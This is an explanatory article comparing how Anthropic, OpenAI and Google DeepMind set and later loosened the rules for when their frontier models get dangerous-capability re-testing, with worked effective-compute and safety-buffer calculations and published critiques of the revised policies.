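# From compute triggers to capability judgements: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed the rule for re-testing their AI models

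## What an evaluation trigger does and how compute came to set it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in May 2024. The catastrophic risks they address are help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that replicate on their own or take over the work of AI research. Under all three frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine how closely the company must guard the model and whether it may release it.

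Such a plan needs a rule about when to test, because a full evaluation is slow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes the aim as finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) warned that serious evaluations may take a great deal of time, since testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first, that is, train it further on selected examples. Without this training, a model that refuses dangerous requests may look as if it could not fulfil them. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In the same policy's test for autonomous behaviour, each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model gets up to ten attempts at each task, with a computing budget of roughly $1,000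 per attempt, and a person then reads the transcripts to learn why it failed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave "about a month" as the ideal time for finishing a full evaluation and deciding what to do about the results.

Models change constantly. A training run can last for months, and after release the developer keeps tuning the model, gives it new tools and finds better ways to prompt it. Running a full evaluation after every change would mean testing without end, but without any re-testing the results would soon describe a model that nobody uses any more. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended testing at set checkpoints during training, at regular intervals after release, and whenever a notable development, such as a major update, makes earlier tests obsolete. An evaluation trigger defines "notable" in advance by setting how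 much change requires the developer to run the full evaluation again.

### When to test and when to strengthen safeguards

An evaluation trigger determines when a developer must test a model, while a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's 2024 policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can set off the trigger many times without coming near a threshold, in which case the safeguards stay the same.

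The separation goes back to the template Anthropic drew on, which came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the parts of a good policy and listed "limits", the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe, separately from "evaluation", the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.

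Public criticism often confuses evaluation triggers with capability thresholds, partly because of the wording of the companies' own documents. Anthropic's 2024 policy calls a capability threshold "a trigger" for moving to stronger safeguards, and elsewhere calls its condition for running a full evaluation a "threshold". A company that loosens its evaluation trigger allows a model to go unexamined for longer, but the level of danger at which the company must act stays the same. Any harm comes from delay, because the model may cross the capability threshold between two tests and the safeguards then arrive late. A company that raises the capability threshold may test as often as before and know exactly what its model can do, yet still leave it less well protected.

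The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in safety frameworks, and argues that they connect more directly to risk than compute thresholds do. That is a good reason not to use compute to decide how heavily to guard a model, but a weaker reason not to use it to schedule tests. If a rough measure triggers a test too early, the developer runs an unnecessary evaluation. Testing too late is more serious, and developers addressed that problem with the safety buffer described below.

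### From training compute to effective compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard unit as the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before a run begins, so it can use compute to schedule tests in advance. A compute rule also avoids the circularity of a rule to test when a model has become more capable, which would require an earlier test to show how capable the model has become.

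None of this would help if compute had little to do with ability. The case that it does rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how performance improves as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), to which Anthropic's 2023 policy links, contains the relation

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.052

Here C is training compute, C₀ is a constant, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The exponent is small, so improvement is slow but steady: doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.5%, and quadrupling it by about 7%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, goes further and maintains that few factors rival compute as a predictor of AI progress at scale, provided one adjusts the figure for better software. (Whether that still holds is a question for later.)

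Effective compute is meant to include the gains that a plain count of FLOP misses when researchers find ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. In Anthropic's 2024 definition, a K-fold increase in effective compute means an improvement in performance equal to what the developer would have got by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. If a company trains a new model with twice the compute, using methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises 4-fold, while the FLOP count only doubles. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same multiplication to estimate growth between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest experiments grew about 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose about 7.5-million-fold.

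A developer has to infer effective compute, roughly as follows. It trains a series of models of different sizes by the old method and fits a curve of loss against compute. It then measures the new model's loss and finds how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. Dividing that figure by the baseline model's compute gives the rise in effective compute. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.00 and the new model a loss of 1.86. With the exponent above, the rise is (2.00 / 1.86)^(1/0.052), or about 4.0, which is enough to set off a 4-fold trigger. If the new model's loss were measured at 1.88, the rise would be about 3.3, which is too small to set it off. Because the curve is so flat, a 1% error in the loss produces an error of about 20% in effective compute.

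The result also depends on the choice of test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is a relative quantity, which has to be normalised against a chosen performance measure, and that research on algorithmic efficiency is sparse. In 2023 Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of such a measure. In 2024 it planned to use a weighted mixture of datasets more closely related to the dangers, including coding and science datasets, and called the method an open research question. The weights could determine whether a model triggers an evaluation. If a model trained on a lot of extra code showed a 5-fold rise on programming and a 2-fold rise on general text, whether it had passed a 4-fold rise overall would depend on how much weight programming was given.

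The gain from better algorithms may also vary with the amount of compute used, so a single multiplier may not describe it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute of C / f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. The paper allows f to vary with C because some innovations help large models more than small ones. For example, a method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 at the size of last year's model and by a factor of 5 at the size of this year's. A developer that measured the gain on small models would then underestimate it for large ones.

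So the original triggers, though stated as numbers, already involved a fair amount of judgement. The developer chose the datasets, the weights and the fitted curve, although the figure 4 was fixed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since extended to more companies) shows that evaluation triggers can be based on benchmark scores or elapsed time as well as compute. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to introducing a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Microsoft's framework has a lighter assessment at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, reasoning that the amount of computing can indicate capability. But METR found that the late-2024 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and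 Google DeepMind all required evaluations when effective compute had risen significantly.

### How the interval and the safety buffer fit together

A model may become dangerous between tests. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that gaps between tests were hard to avoid because developers train models in discrete sizes and evaluating a model during training takes effort. It therefore planned a safety buffer, with tests that would give a warning somewhat below the capability threshold so that the model would still be under the threshold at that point.

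How far below the threshold the alarm must be set depends on the interval between tests. The developer tests after every I-fold rise in effective compute, where I is the interval. The alarm goes off at 1/B of the effective compute at which the model would reach the threshold, where B is the buffer. In the worst case, a model falls just short of setting off the alarm at one test, and its effective compute has grown I-fold by the next. It is still below the threshold only if B is at least as large as I.

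For example, suppose a model would reach the capability threshold at an effective compute of 60 units, and the developer tests after every 4-fold rise.

- With a 2-fold buffer, the alarm is set at 30. A model tested at 29 passes. The next test comes at 116, when the model has gone far beyond the threshold.
- With a 4-fold buffer, the alarm is set at 15. A model tested at 14.9 passes, and the next test, at 59.6, catches it with almost nothing to spare.
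- With a 6-fold buffer, the alarm is set at 10. A model tested at 9.9 passes, and the next test catches it at 39.6. It can grow another 1.5-fold before it reaches 60.

Anthropic's original design set a 4-fold interval between evaluations and a 6-fold buffer. The company made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the evaluations. Google DeepMind stated the same principle but gave no number for the buffer. Its early-warning tests were meant to flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of evaluations.

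The time a 1.5-fold margin allows for testing depends on how fast the model's effective compute is growing, which may be very fast within a single large run. A run that proceeds at an even pace and ends at 10 times the effective compute of the last tested model passes the 4-fold mark when it is 40% complete and the 6-fold mark at 60%. If the run lasts 100 days, that leaves 20 days for the tests, less than the month that Anthropic later allowed. This calculation assumes that ability grows in step with the compute used so far, which Anthropic cautioned may not be true partway through training. It also assumes the worst case, in which the last model came just short of setting off the alarm. Still, the example shows why the 2023 policy required a test after every 4-fold jump, even in the middle of a run.

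The buffer must also cover improvements from post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on large datasets, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training can make a model considerably more able with little extra training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the amount of additional training compute that would have brought the same improvement. These gains multiply with increases in training compute. If tests come every 4-fold rise in compute and new post-training techniques add a 2-fold gain before the next round, the buffer must be 4 × 2 = 8-fold, so a 6-fold buffer is too small.

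METR (2024) recommended extra safety margin for this reason. It distinguished improvements the developer makes between one round of tests and the next from those made by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). More frequent testing can catch the developer's own improvements, and Anthropic's first policy accordingly had a second trigger, a re-test every three months. Only the safety margin helps with a stolen copy, because re-testing can't stop outsiders from improving it.

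A very large buffer would cause false alarms for models that are nowhere near dangerous. METR wanted evaluations that reliably catch early warnings without frequent false alarms, and doubted whether the young science of testing could yet deliver both. The tests also don't measure effective compute, the unit in which the buffer was set. Anthropic's test for autonomous behaviour used a threshold of 50% success on the set of tasks, which the company described as conservative and as a way of putting the buffer into practice. Translating a 6-fold buffer into a success rate requires a forecast of how scores rise with compute. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that the science was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer, and dropped the 6-fold figure.

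### How long the original intervals lasted

Converting a multiple of effective compute into months between tests requires a growth rate, and the appendix to Anthropic's 2024 policy contains one. It puts the growth in compute for training leading models at 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024, with better algorithms contributing a further 2.8-fold and post-training a further 3-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. Anthropic calculated the figure for a different purpose, to define what would count as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress (two years' growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold).

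The evidence for the three parts varies in strength. The first two come from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate for algorithms is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a scaling law to models from different years. The study treated progress as if each model had more parameters and data than it really had, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Anthropic calls the 3-fold figure for post-training an "informal estimate".

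Whether to include that last figure depends on the definition of effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 definition included improvements to fine-tuning, while its 2024 definition referred to pretrained models and covered post-training with a separate time-based trigger. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a K-fold rise takes 12 × ln K / ln g months, where g is about 11.8 (4.2 × 2.8) without post-training and about 35 with it.

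| Original interval | Months without post-training | Months with post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind) | 8.7 | 6.0 |

Because growth compounds, Google DeepMind's 6-fold interval lasted only about 2.6 times as long as OpenAI's 2-fold interval. The table also shows that an alarm must sound at least two to three months before the threshold with a 2-fold interval, and at least six to nine months before it with a 6-fold interval. A developer that tests rarely therefore runs fewer evaluations, but it may have to hold back a model that is still most of a year from being dangerous.

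Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had their three-month rules for fine-tuning progress. At the rates above, compute would rise only 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold in three months. On the historical trend, the three months would have passed well before either company reached its compute trigger. The compute trigger would have mattered mainly when a company trained a model much larger than its last.

These durations all depend on growth rates estimated for 2018 to 2024. The informal figure for post-training has little effect on them. If the gain were 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, a 4-fold rise would take 5.3 months instead of 4.7. The overall rate matters more. A 4-fold rise would take 3.6 months at 100-fold a year and more than ten months at 5-fold a year. The rates also describe the leading models of the whole industry, smoothed over six years. A single company's progress is less even, with quiet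 months between large training runs, so it may see a 4-fold rise twice in one year and not at all in the next.

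## Anthropic, October 2024: the "notably more capable" standard

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to rewrite its evaluation trigger. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy applied from 19 September 2023, and version 2.0 replaced it on 15 October 2024. The new version kept the 4-fold compute figure and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Most of the loosening was in the parts of the policy around the trigger: the safety buffer, the testing instructions, and how often anyone had to check whether a test was due. Two smaller revisions left the new trigger unchanged, and then the rewrite that Anthropic dated 24 February 2026 dropped its compute number.

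### The rule of September 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months even without such a jump, to keep track of improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were for abilities that would move a model up to the next AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. All Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. At ASL-3, the company would have to secure a model well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it. Before release, outside experts would also have to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model.

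Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) that it was applying both conditions, with the three-month re-test used only for its most capable model.

Two other numbers supported the trigger. One was the 6-fold safety buffer, which guarded against both danger and excessive caution. If a test gave a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the warning had come too early, because the buffer was larger than 6-fold and the model was nowhere near dangerous, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training.

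The other number, 1%, concerned elicitation and appeared in the definition of an ASL-3 model, not in the testing schedule. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or if someone could bring it out with further post-training costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to ask what less than $1 million of further post-training could achieve. Anthropic had in mind someone who steals a copy of the model and fine-tunes it.

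Anthropic expected to test more often as the risks grew. In 2023, it wrote that higher safety levels might require an evaluation after every doubling of effective compute.

### The two steps of version 2.0

Version 2.0 put a preliminary assessment in front of the full evaluation. Anthropic would "routinely" check its models, new and existing, to find out whether any was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a full evaluation. A model met that standard if at least one of these conditions held:

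- It performs notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a rise of 4-fold or more in effective compute.
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

If neither condition held, "no further testing is necessary". If either did, the company would run a full evaluation and ideally reach its decision within about a month.

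Anthropic tied "notably more capable" to two numbers, so the standard was still a fixed trigger, even though the phrase sounds subjective. The comparison was also fairly demanding. It was made against the last model fully tested, not the last one released, so small steps added up. If a company released two models in a row, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, only the second would need a full evaluation.

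The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full evaluation "in their discretion" when a model met neither condition. The clause did not let the officer waive an evaluation once a model had met the 4-fold or six-month condition.

A different clause gave the officer more discretion. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive, and try to clarify the wording at the next revision. Critics soon pointed out that the word "routinely" was unclear. The officer could not cancel an evaluation that was plainly due, but could help decide when one was due if the text was unclear.

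The figure of 4 was also only as firm as the unit it counted. In the footnote that calls its measurement an open research question, Anthropic added that "we may replace it with another metric in a similar spirit". A 4-fold rise on a new metric might represent more or less progress than a 4-fold rise on the old one. (Whether outsiders could have checked the figure on either metric is a later question.)

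| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute | A rise of 4-fold or more on tests in risk-relevant domains |
| Time | Every 3 months | 6 months of accumulated tuning and elicitation gains |
| Tests during training | Required at each 4-fold rise | No explicit requirement |
| Officer's discretion to add tests | Not mentioned | Yes |
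| Safety buffer | 6-fold | No number; informal forecasts instead |
| Elicitation | Up to 1% of training cost | Enough to match a realistic attacker |

Version 2.0 drops the words "including if this occurs mid-training", a change that appears in the table but not in Anthropic's list of changes. The company still planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the initial training on large datasets, so it would presumably have noticed when a model passed the 4-fold mark. But it no longer promised to run the tests at that point. That promise had some value because a large run can go from 4-fold to 6-fold in a few weeks, as the previous section showed.

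### What the two conditions left uncovered

Anthropic's 2024 definition of effective compute no longer counted gains from fine-tuning, so the six-month condition covered them, along with gains from better prompting and agent software (the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Anthropic used elapsed time to track these improvements because it had no metric for their effect.

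Anthropic informally estimated that post-training adds the equivalent of 3-fold more compute a year. At that rate, it adds about 1.3-fold in three months and about 1.7-fold in six. A model could therefore fall just short of both conditions and still be almost 7-fold (4 × 1.7) ahead of the last model tested. Under the 2023 definition, Anthropic would have had to test it at 4-fold in total. An advance that large would also have exceeded the 6-fold buffer, had the company kept it.

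This depends on how fast post-training improves. If it improved 16-fold a year, six months of tuning alone would equal a 4-fold rise in effective compute, and a model could make the whole jump the compute condition was meant to detect without any new pretraining. For the model to be tested before the six months were up, the officer would have to choose to test it.

The longer interval also made the compute threshold more important. At the historical pace, a 4-fold rise from pretraining takes 6.7 months, so the old three-month rule nearly always triggered a test first. With a six-month interval, the two conditions are met at nearly the same time, and a company scaling slightly faster than the trend reaches the 4-fold threshold first.

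### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports the results of the company's first review of its own compliance. Anthropic had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and had found the policy unclear on how to record changes to the placeholder tests in the 2023 text. Some evaluations had also left out standard techniques that might have raised the scores slightly, such as chain-of-thought (having the model reason step by step before answering) and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts).

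Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and reported that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

The three-day lapse is weak evidence for a longer interval. Three days is about 3% of a quarter, and Anthropic could have allowed two weeks' grace. The lapse even supports the old rule, since a fixed date let the company notice and admit that it was late.

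Anthropic gives a better argument in the changelog at the end of version 2.0. It found that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is plausible, because a month-long round of evaluations takes up a third of the year if repeated every three months, and a sixth if repeated every six.

Some of the work is also hard to do quickly. In its May 2024 reflections, Anthropic described trials in which people with access to a model compete against people who have only a search engine. Such trials need enough participants and a sound measure of what experts can do unaided. Tests of autonomous behaviour need realistic virtual environments, secure infrastructure and staff to review what the model does on the open internet. A shortage of time may also explain the missing elicitation techniques, though Anthropic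 did not make that connection.

Yet version 1.0 had allowed evaluations in stages of increasing difficulty. Testers could begin with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough one only if the model scored well, so a quarterly round for a model far from dangerous capabilities could have been short. Neither the changelog nor the review explains why this provision did not ease the burden on the teams.

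The quality of the tests was in dispute. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, challenged the company's belief that it ran little risk of having substantially underestimated its models. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.) He pointed out that Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, its leading model of early 2024, had expected the opposite. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in its evaluations and took part in the revision, replied that the company had failed to draw out the model's full ability, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken it past them.

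If Hubinger was right, the gap between tests mattered little in 2024, because no plausible improvement over a few extra months would have made the models dangerous. This reasoning is weaker for models closer to a threshold. Testers then need both short intervals between tests and thorough elicitation, but they have limited time to divide between the two.

Anthropic dropped the 6-fold buffer because the science could not yet support a confident figure. That was candid, but an uncertain estimate can also be a reason to choose a larger buffer.

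Under version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to argue, after each full evaluation, that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training techniques. The argument included an informal forecast of how much the scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. The forecasts were therefore as poorly informed as the buffer, and they included no number that anyone could later check.

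In May 2024 Anthropic wrote that fixing in advance which test results would count as intolerable helped to keep production pressures from eroding its standards, though it meant using "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". The same argument applies to fixed numbers for deciding when to test. A company late with a profitable model has a strong incentive to find that the model isn't very different from the last one, and a number set a year earlier makes that finding harder to reach.

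### "Routinely" and the missing deadline

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the trigger was the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen 4-fold, and to run a full evaluation if so, but it had not said how often it would check. He thought Anthropic should instead promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, and he judged the new rule weaker than the old one.

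Hubinger found the objection contradictory. As he read it, Stein-Perlman first said that the policy required a full evaluation at least every six months, then asked for that same requirement.

Stein-Perlman answered with an example. If "routinely" means at least once every two months, Anthropic could run a preliminary assessment 5.5 months after the last full evaluation and do nothing, because six months have not passed. At the next preliminary assessment, at 7.5 months, it would find that a full evaluation is due. It would then have gone more than six months without one while following the policy.

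The compute condition does not necessarily close the gap. On the historical trend, effective compute from pretraining would have risen about 3.1-fold by 5.5 months, too little to require a test, and about 4.7-fold by 7.5 months. Including post-training, the model would have about 9 times the effective compute of the last one tested when the full evaluation began, and about 12 times if the evaluation took the month that Anthropic allowed.

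Stein-Perlman was right about the text. The six-month condition determines what a preliminary assessment will find, but it sets no deadline, because those assessments have no schedule. Hubinger may well have been right about what the company meant to do. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended a gap of no more than six months, and said he was more annoyed by the lack of clarity than worried that the company would test too rarely. He invited Hubinger to state outright that Anthropic would run a comprehensive assessment at least every six months until it next changed the policy.

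He cared about the wording partly because he wanted to compare companies, which is hard when none of them has clearly committed to anything. He also applied what he called the LeCun test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would still be adequate at a company whose leaders did not share its authors' worries. This was a fair test because Anthropic had said in the policy that it hoped other companies would draw on it as a prototype. A company that cared little about the risk could have read "routinely" as once a year.

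Another participant in the discussion offered a fairly persuasive defence of the new wording. The old rule seemed to require Anthropic to *finish* each round within three months of finishing the last. That is hard to promise without knowing how long a round will take, and the requirement probably led to the three-day lapse. Under the new rule, the six months determine when a round should *start*, so Anthropic would no longer have to cut a round short to meet a date. But the same participant pointed out that this also meant the company was no longer committed to completing an assessment every six months. Anthropic could have addressed both the unpredictable length of rounds and Stein-Perlman's objection by adding a clause that promised to start each round by a fixed date.

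The six-month interval seemed fine to Stein-Perlman for the time being. Once models came closer to being dangerous, or progress sped up, he thought people should be uncomfortable relying on tests up to six months old instead of testing the final model before its release. He also saw a drawback to requiring tests before every release, because the company would have to delay the release and would be tempted to rush the tests.

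### SaferAI's charge of vagueness

The broadest criticism of version 2.0 came from Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. He argued that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it to act appropriately. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company learned more, and feared that the extra leeway would lead Anthropic to favour scaling over safety as competition grew.

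Papadatos's main example was the capability threshold for autonomy. In version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks. In version 2.0, the corresponding threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. His comparison is slightly unfair, because the old threshold concerned a model's ability to replicate on its own, while the new one concerns AI research. Anthropic had turned the old threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and preparation. Still, it is easier to count successes on a list of tasks than to decide whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

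Stein-Perlman accepted part of the charge. He thought the threshold for AI research was much higher and the requirements for releasing an ASL-3 model somewhat weaker, but that the threshold for biological and similar weapons was roughly unchanged. He also thought the security standard was no weaker, since both versions were quite vague. He agreed that the policy as a whole had become vaguer, but doubted that the old one had ever contained precisely defined thresholds. The 50% figure was almost the only candidate, and Anthropic had described the five tasks behind it as examples and placeholders.

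Almost none of this concerns the evaluation trigger. Version 2.0 came close to stating exactly when Anthropic would test while remaining vague about what result would alarm it. The 4-fold figure and the six months were as definite as anything in the 2023 policy, but the evaluation that followed was less definite than before, because Anthropic now built a case from whatever tests seemed best at the time. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one in advance.

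A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took the complaint further, calling the new version "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous". The commenter wrote that practically nothing was predefined any longer and that the decision lay with a chief executive who had every incentive to release the model. The point about incentives is sound, but the trigger was still predefined. The two numbers determined when a full evaluation was due, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then judge its results.

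SaferAI's 2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35% for the maturity of its risk management, down from its score in the first round in October 2024. The 35% was still the highest score of any company, ahead of OpenAI at 33%, but SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Because the score covers risk management as a whole, it can't show how much of the drop, if any, came from the change in when Anthropic tests.

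### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025, with version 2.1 on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May. Version 2.1 divided the capability thresholds more finely. The weapons threshold, for example, now had one level for helping people with basic technical training and a higher one for helping state programmes. Neither revision changed the wording of the evaluation trigger or the footnote on effective compute.

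Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and an improved version, Claude Opus 4.1, on 5 August. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and safety testing, repeats the rule that a full evaluation is due when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* (2025) quotes the company's finding that the new model "does not meet either criterion relative to Claude Opus 4". Anthropic tested it anyway, though Mowshowitz observed that this finding made both the testing under the policy and the system card optional.

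Opus 4.1 appeared 75 days after Opus 4, well short of the six months in the time condition. Anthropic had evaluated Opus 4 before releasing it, so the three-month limit in the 2023 rule would have required a new test by 22 August at the latest, 17 days after Opus 4.1 appeared. Under version 2.2, the company could have waited until about November.

The compute condition is harder to assess, because a rise "below 4-fold" could be anything from no increase to almost 4-fold. But Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.1*, cites a report of improvement from one customer, Windsurf, which makes programming software. Windsurf reported that Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by one standard deviation on its benchmark of junior developers' tasks, roughly the same leap as from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

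Windsurf's result illustrates how a model could improve substantially without meeting either condition. If the improvement came mainly from post-training, a measure of the pretrained model would hardly have reflected it, however large it was, and the time-based condition would not have been met for another three and a half months. The result does not show that Anthropic got the answer wrong, because the benchmark covers one kind of programming, a customer ran it, and nobody can convert a standard deviation on it into a multiple of effective compute.

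Anthropic had placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and did the same with Opus 4.1, so the stronger safeguards against theft and misuse already applied. A skipped evaluation could therefore have missed only a model dangerous enough to need ASL-4. However, Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that it might test after every 2-fold rise once its models moved up a safety level. They had now done so, but the interval in its policy was still 4-fold.

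In this case Anthropic did more than its rule required, which counts in its favour and suggests that in 2025 the trigger set a minimum for its testing. But a company can stop voluntary tests without breaking or amending its policy. Anthropic would still have complied with version 2.2 if it had released Opus 4.1 with no dangerous-capability tests.

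## OpenAI, April 2025: from doubled compute to a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold

Six months after Anthropic revised its evaluation trigger but kept the compute figure, OpenAI dropped its own figure. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, bases re-testing on whether a new release might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, rather than on growth in effective compute. The change made testing more certain when OpenAI releases a model but less certain during training.

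### The doubling rule of December 2023

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This included running them "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

The doubling was thus a minimum within a broader promise, which already depended on judgement because someone had to decide which changes were trivial. OpenAI also defined the minimum loosely, without explaining how it would measure effective compute, which earlier model it would compare the new one with, or what made a breakthrough major. Anthropic allowed a larger rise in effective compute between tests but was clearer about what it was measuring.

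Taken literally, though, OpenAI's rule was the strictest of the three companies'. In the earlier example, a 100-day training run proceeds at an even pace and ends at 10 times the effective compute of the last tested model. It passes 2 times that model's effective compute on day 20, 4 times on day 40 and 8 times on day 80, so OpenAI would have had to test the unfinished model three times. Anthropic's 2023 rule would have required one test, on day 40.

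OpenAI needed tests during training because the beta restricted development as well as release. The company graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and it would not develop a model further if a risk was still critical after safeguards. It planned periodic tests of checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model. Its Preparedness team ran the tests and was to report monthly to the company's leadership and board.

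### What version 2 covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the corresponding risks. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written case that its protections are good enough. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work.

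The capability thresholds cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

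OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that fall under the framework:

- Every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3.
- Any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it.
- A significant change in how people can use an existing model, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply.
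- Incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.

The example about changed conditions covers a case that a compute rule would miss. Suppose OpenAI publishes the weights of a model that it previously ran only on its own servers. The model's effective compute has not changed, so a doubling rule would not require a test. But outsiders could now fine-tune the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI could no longer monitor how they used it. Under version 2, the company has to assess the model again, and the tests should include fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), concluded that an assessment can clear a model only for a stated set of conditions, not for release in general.

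The word "unexpectedly" narrows the example about updates. An update that brings a large gain OpenAI had predicted does not fit the description, although it might count as a new frontier model. OpenAI also does not name an earlier model against which to measure the gain. Eight successive updates that each raise effective compute by 10% would together slightly more than double it, but none need look significant or unexpected by itself.

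A footnote narrows this example further. When OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it has already found to be below the High level, the result "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. (To quantize a model is to store its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory and computation to run.) The exemption is easy to defend for quantization, which adds no new training, but harder to defend for fine-tuning. OpenAI argues for the revision, as discussed below, on the grounds that models can gain new abilities without much additional training, so derived models are among the places where it should expect surprises.

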